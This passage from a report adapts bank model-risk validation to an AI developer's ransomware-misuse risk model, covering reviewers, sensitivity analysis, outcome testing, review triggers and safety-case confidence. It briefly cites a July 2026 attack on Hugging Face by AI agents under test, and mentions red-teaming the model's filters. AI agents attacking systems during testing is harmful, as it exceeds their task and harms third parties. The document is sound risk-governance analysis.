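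Other countries define the subject differently. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority wants banks to treat model risk as a discipline in its own right, but the five principles in its *SS1/23* (2023) apply only to firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) has set the broadest scope. Its *Guideline E-23*, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers insurers as well as banks. According to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall, it applies to any model that "processes input data to generate results", whereas the previous version covered only quantitative estimates. Some firms asked for a narrower definition, but OSFI replied that it had kept it broad on purpose. A Canadian bank that licensed the cyber model and also modelled its risks would have to manage both the cyber model and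 the risk model under the guideline.

American regulators have since addressed AI separately. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied SR 26-2, promised a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future", but no public report indicates that the agencies have issued it. On 4 November 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that examiners should focus more on a system's autonomy and the consequences of its actions than on its sophistication. The framework also says that a single validation may not be enough for a system whose behaviour changes with updates or prompts. It imposes no new requirements, but Schroeder, in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, notes that banks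 typically follow such guidance closely.

All these documents concern banks and other financial firms. An AI developer that validates its risk model does so voluntarily or because the AI Office asks how it knows its estimates are sound.

### Who could challenge the model

SaferAI's reviewers had influence as well as expertise, since Murray and colleagues usually accepted their corrections to the baselines. But the project itself recruited them, and they mainly checked values. Effective challenge would also cover the choice of steps, the choice of benchmarks and the assumption that attackers have full use of the AI model.

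The developer will find it hard to recruit validators who are both expert and independent. Its own security researchers wrote the scenarios, so they are not independent. Outside security firms know ransomware well, but those that would get early access under staged release have a commercial interest in the result. Internal auditors have standing, but the Federal Reserve and the other agencies see the auditors' role as judging whether the validation process works, not doing the validation themselves.

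A statistician and a former ransomware investigator could review the model together, as long as neither works for a firm on the access list. They would report to the chief risk officer. To give them authority, the company could require a written answer to each finding before the release. If a year of findings hasn't changed a number or delayed a decision, the review isn't effective, however well qualified the reviewers are.

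Reviewers normally finish their review before anyone uses a model. The agencies accept that an urgent need may make this impossible. In that case, the bank should tell users about the limitations and restrict how they use the results. With six weeks in total, the developer will probably need that exception for part of the work.

### Which assumptions carry the result

Suppose the developer took its multiplier of 3.75 from a risk model built like SaferAI's, in which nothing stops attackers from using the AI model's dangerous capabilities. The reviewers can then ask how far each assumption would have to move before wide release met the $5 million limit. The added loss is

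baseline attacks × (multiplier − 1) × loss per attack × share of the increase that survives the filters

| Assumption | Value used | Wide release meets the limit if it is | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks per year without AI | 40 | Below about 9 | Police records, which support a range of 10 to 120 |
| Loss per attack | $200,000 | Below about $45,000 | Past claims, which probably miss the very worst attacks |
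| Multiplier from AI | 3.75 | Below about 1.6 | Expert estimates |
| Share of the increase that survives the filters | 100% | Below about 23% | None |

The last row matters most. The risk model doesn't estimate the effect of the filters, and filters that prevented four-fifths of the increase would reduce the added loss to $4.4 million. This item would also be the quickest in the table to improve, because the developer can test the filters directly by having skilled attackers try to get useful help through the public version.

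Changing one assumption at a time makes the result look more robust than it is. Halving any single value leaves wide release above the limit, but lowering several together can bring it below. With 20 baseline attacks, a loss of $150,000 per attack and a multiplier of 2.5, the added loss is $4.5 million. None of these changes is extreme, and someone who overestimated one figure may well have overestimated the others.

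Another useful test is to remove one expert at a time. When Murray and colleagues combined their human panel's answers for ransomware against small firms, the average total loss was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated results, because a minority of very high results pulled it up. Suppose eight experts put the multiplier at 3 and the ninth puts it at 30. The average is 6 with the ninth expert and 3 without, so wide release adds either $40 million or $16 million a year. The experts' disagreement is large, but it doesn't affect the decision.

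Some faults are in the model's structure, and changing the input values will not reveal them. Murray and colleagues ask experts for the chance of each step given success at the previous one. This works if the experts take "success at the previous step" to mean that the attacker has completed every step so far. If they take it to mean only the step just before, the overall estimate can be far too low. In a ten-step attack where half the attackers succeed at each step 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, about 17% of all attacks succeed. An attacker who has completed the first nine steps is almost certainly from the more skilled half and has a 90% chance at the tenth, but an attacker known only to have completed the ninth has, on average, a 75% chance. An analyst who uses 60% for the first step and 75% for each of the others gets 4.5%, about a quarter of the true figure. Reviewers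 could ask a few experts the question in both forms and see whether the answers differ.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

A bank that estimates a 2% chance of default for each of 10,000 loans can check the estimate a year later by counting the defaults. According to the agencies, comparing estimates with outcomes in this way helps to evaluate expert judgement when a model relies heavily on it. Models of AI misuse rely almost entirely on expert judgement, but there are no recorded cases of the most serious scenarios to compare with their estimates.

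Even for ransomware, where attacks happen every week, the developer's release decision removes much of the evidence needed to test the risk model. If the developer releases the AI model in stages and 5% of attackers get access, the risk model predicts 5.5 attacks a year on top of the existing 40. With one victim in four reporting, the police count would rise from 10 to about 11, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate of $22 million for wide release, which determined the decision, is never tested because wide release didn't happen. An exaggerated estimate that leads to caution can therefore go uncorrected indefinitely.

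The developer could test the risk model if a competitor widely released an equally capable model. The risk model would then predict about 150 successful attacks a year, which would mean nine police reports a quarter instead of two or three. If that prediction were right, the police would receive three or fewer reports in a quarter less than 2% of the time, so a count that low would be evidence against it. But if only one victim in six reports, a count that low would occur 13% of the time even with 150 attacks a year. The developer therefore needs a good estimate of the reporting rate before it can learn much from the outcome.

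Analysts have to rely on indirect tests to validate a risk model for a blackout or a biological attack. Each test can reveal errors in part of the model, but none can confirm its final probability.

Forecasts of intermediate steps are the most practical to test. Before a test, the modellers might write down that skilled testers using the AI model will get into between 40% and 60% of practice networks. If the testers get into 4 out of 40, the estimate for that step is wrong, at least for those testers and networks. The test doesn't measure how many criminals will try. The estimate of total risk could also be wrong even if the forecast for every step is correct, because the steps may succeed or fail together.

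Near misses are useful for refuting claims that a barrier holds. If the monitoring team learns of 20 attempts to obtain a vetted account by deception and finds that 6 succeeded, the assumption that vetting keeps out 95% of attackers is almost certainly too optimistic. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents under test was enough on its own to refute the assumption that every attack starts with a human attacker. A year with no detected incidents refutes much less, since the barriers may have held, the team may have missed the break-ins, or nobody may have tried.

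Analysts can also test the risk model by predicting a past period from earlier data, which bankers call out-of-time testing. For example, they could use only evidence available at the end of 2024, including the test scores of that period's AI models, to predict ransomware losses for 2025. They could then compare the prediction with insurers' claims. If the risk model predicts that losses will triple but claims rise by only a tenth, the risk model is flawed. Criminals may have adopted AI slowly, or firms may have improved their defences, but a risk model that mispredicts losses because it omits those factors doesn't meet the developer's needs.

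However, the modellers already know roughly what happened in the past period and may have unintentionally adjusted the model to fit. Any such test also covers only the weaker AI of the past, so it cannot show who is right about the strongest AI, on which SaferAI's experts disagreed most.

Comparing rival models can expose errors even when there are no observed outcomes to check them against. SaferAI's human and simulated experts sometimes differed more than tenfold in their estimates of the increase in losses. When two estimates differ that much, at least one is wrong by more than a factor of three. This comparison tests only the estimates, because both groups used the same baseline and the same list of steps. A better rival model would start from different evidence, such as insurance claims, and be built by people who did not see the first model until they had finished.

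### A validation record

The reviewers can record their findings on one page, which should accompany the loss estimate wherever it is used. Here is an invented example for the ransomware model.

| Item | Finding |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare wide and staged release of the cyber model over one year |
| Materiality | High: it informs a release and the report to the AI Office |
| Reviewers | A statistician and a former ransomware investigator; neither works for a firm that would get early access |
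| Conceptual soundness | Partly adequate. Two experts misread the question about successive steps, and the modellers asked them again. The benchmarks don't test deception. |
| Key assumption | The filters prevent none of the increase. Nobody has tested this. |
| Sensitivity | Halving any one value does not change the decision; moderate changes to three values do |
| Outcomes | None for wide release. The modellers have recorded forecasts for three steps, with results due in May. |
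| Shared inputs | The regret table uses the same baseline, so its agreement with this model is not independent support |
| Forbidden uses | Justifying wide release; estimating the risk of blackouts or biological attacks; publishing the total without its range |
| Verdict | Approved with limits until 1 July. The model gives no sufficient reason to depart from staged release. |

The verdict is weaker than the claim that wide release is too dangerous, which would require testing the filters. It is strong enough for the decision because staged release is the default. If wide release had been the default, the same findings would have been a poor basis for blocking it.

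The uses that a validation forbids are as important as its verdict. The agencies warn that even a sound model can carry high risk if people misuse it, and a dollar figure for ransomware is easy to misuse because somebody will want to apply it to the next AI model or to a different crime. A developer that copies SaferAI's numbers into its own model should also copy the researchers' warning against basing decisions on them. The agencies expect banks to validate what they buy from vendors, and developers should likewise validate the estimates they borrow.

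### When to review the model again

SR 26-2 sets no fixed interval for reviews, and the OCC points out that it never required community banks to validate their models every year. A year or more between reviews may be fine for a model of mortgage defaults, but a year is too long for a model of AI misuse.

In February 2026, Britain's AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks leading AI models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length grows about 1.8-fold in four months, 2.4-fold in six and nearly sixfold in twelve. If, when the reviewers signed the record, the best models could complete an attack that takes a skilled person six hours, then by the next annual review they could complete one that takes 35 hours. In May, AISI reported models above that trend, so 35 hours may be too low. SaferAI's measure of current AI dates from October 2025, and on the February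 trend, task length would have grown about eightfold between then and December 2026.

If AI models can complete tasks six times as long, losses don't necessarily rise sixfold, because attackers also need time, targets and a way to get paid. SaferAI's estimates also cover several levels of capability, so progress alone doesn't make them obsolete until an AI model solves the hardest of the selected tasks.

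It makes more sense to tie reviews to events than to the calendar. The developer could use these triggers:

| Trigger | What to reopen |
|---|---|
| An AI model reliably solves a harder selected task than the estimates assume | The factors that depend on AI; if no harder task remains, the whole expert elicitation |
| AISI's measure of cyber task length has doubled since the last review | The choice of benchmarks and the list of forbidden uses |
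| A result falls outside the range the modellers recorded | The factor that the forecast tested |
| An incident or near miss fits no scenario | The structure of the model |
| The developer changes its filters or its vetting | The share of attackers with access |
| Somebody wants to use the model for another decision | The purpose, the materiality and the sensitivity tests |
| Four months have passed | Everything that no other trigger has reopened |

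Most of these triggers reopen only part of the model, which keeps the work manageable. Requiring a full validation after every new release from any AI company would soon exhaust the reviewers, and they would start approving things without reading them. The four-month limit is a backstop for gradual changes that nobody notices. It also coincides with the end of vetted access, when the developer has to decide again.

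### The danger of false comfort

Critics may object that bank practice gives false comfort when there are no outcomes to test against. The most important check on a bank's credit model is the comparison of its predictions with thousands of real defaults. Readers may assume that a misuse model described as "validated" has passed the same check.

In a related complaint about how banks govern AI, the American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that controls that exist mainly on paper can be worse than useless, because they make an unaddressed risk look managed. It notes that Enron had a risk committee and WorldCom had internal audit. It also recalls that before 2008, banks' models underestimated how far losses would move together in a crisis and produced wrong results with confidence.

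Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, when SR 11-7 still applied. According to the Federal Reserve's review, the bank's own model showed interest-rate risk above its internal limit. In 2022, on weak evidence, the bank changed the model's assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits, which lowered the reported risk even though the bank still held the same bonds. An AI developer whose risk model blocks a profitable release could adjust an expert estimate in the same way. The adjustment would be harder to spot because there would be no outcomes to contradict it.

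The best argument for validation is that it makes more people aware of what hasn't been tested in the model. Without a validation record, the chief executive would see only the $22 million figure and perhaps a range. The record also shows that the figure assumes the filters are useless and that no outcome supports it.

This reply holds only if the record can include findings that count against the developer. If reviewers always return "approved with limits", the verdict soon becomes meaningless, especially if nobody enforces the limits. The developer should therefore publish how often its reviewers have rejected a risk model, and keep every old version of the model so that reviewers can see whether an assumption changed just after an unwelcome result. It should also describe the model as "reviewed, not tested against outcomes", which is clumsy but accurate, instead of just "validated".

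### Confidence in a safety case

Reviewers of a risk model start with a number and ask what supports it. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, addresses the same problem by starting with a claim, such as "deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Its writers break that claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one.

Barrett and colleagues examine an example argument that an AI system is too weak to help attackers, even without safeguards. The developer can't use that argument for the cyber model, which is plainly capable. It would have to argue that its safeguards contain the danger, and that argument would depend on the same untested filters as the loss estimate.

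Barrett and colleagues separate the probability in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. They compare this with a weather forecaster, who can predict sunshine and also report how often such predictions turn out right. The distinction matters a great deal for rare catastrophes. Suppose the risk model puts the yearly chance of a blackout at 0.1%, and the reviewers are 80% confident in the model. If it is wrong, they think the chance could be around 5%. The overall estimate is then

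80% × 0.1% + 20% × 5% = 1.08%

If a developer's model puts a risk at 0.1%, the developer is 80% confident in the model, and the risk is 5% if the model is wrong, the overall estimate is 1.08%. That is about eleven times the model's figure, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. With 95% confidence in the model, the overall estimate is still about 0.35%. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2010) argues more generally that when a calculation yields a very small probability, the chance of a flaw in the calculation may matter more than the result. The 5% is a guess, so 1.08% is not a measurement, but a developer that reports 0.1% has in effect assumed that its model cannot be wrong.

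Confidence is at least as hard to quantify as risk. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to find it very hard to reach the confidence that even a small part of a safety case requires, especially for claims about the future. To make the estimates more reproducible, they propose replacing human experts with a panel of language models. Outsiders could then check how the developer got its figures, though reproducible figures can still be wrong.

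Their method for handling doubts is easier to adopt. They want people from outside the company to look for "defeaters", reasons why the argument might fail. The developer then ranks these by how much each would reduce confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to prove justified, and how much work it would take to resolve. For the cyber model, doubt about the filters comes first, since a few weeks of testing could resolve it and the answer could change the decision. Doubt about the number of past attacks ranks near the bottom because resolving it would take months and would not affect the decision.
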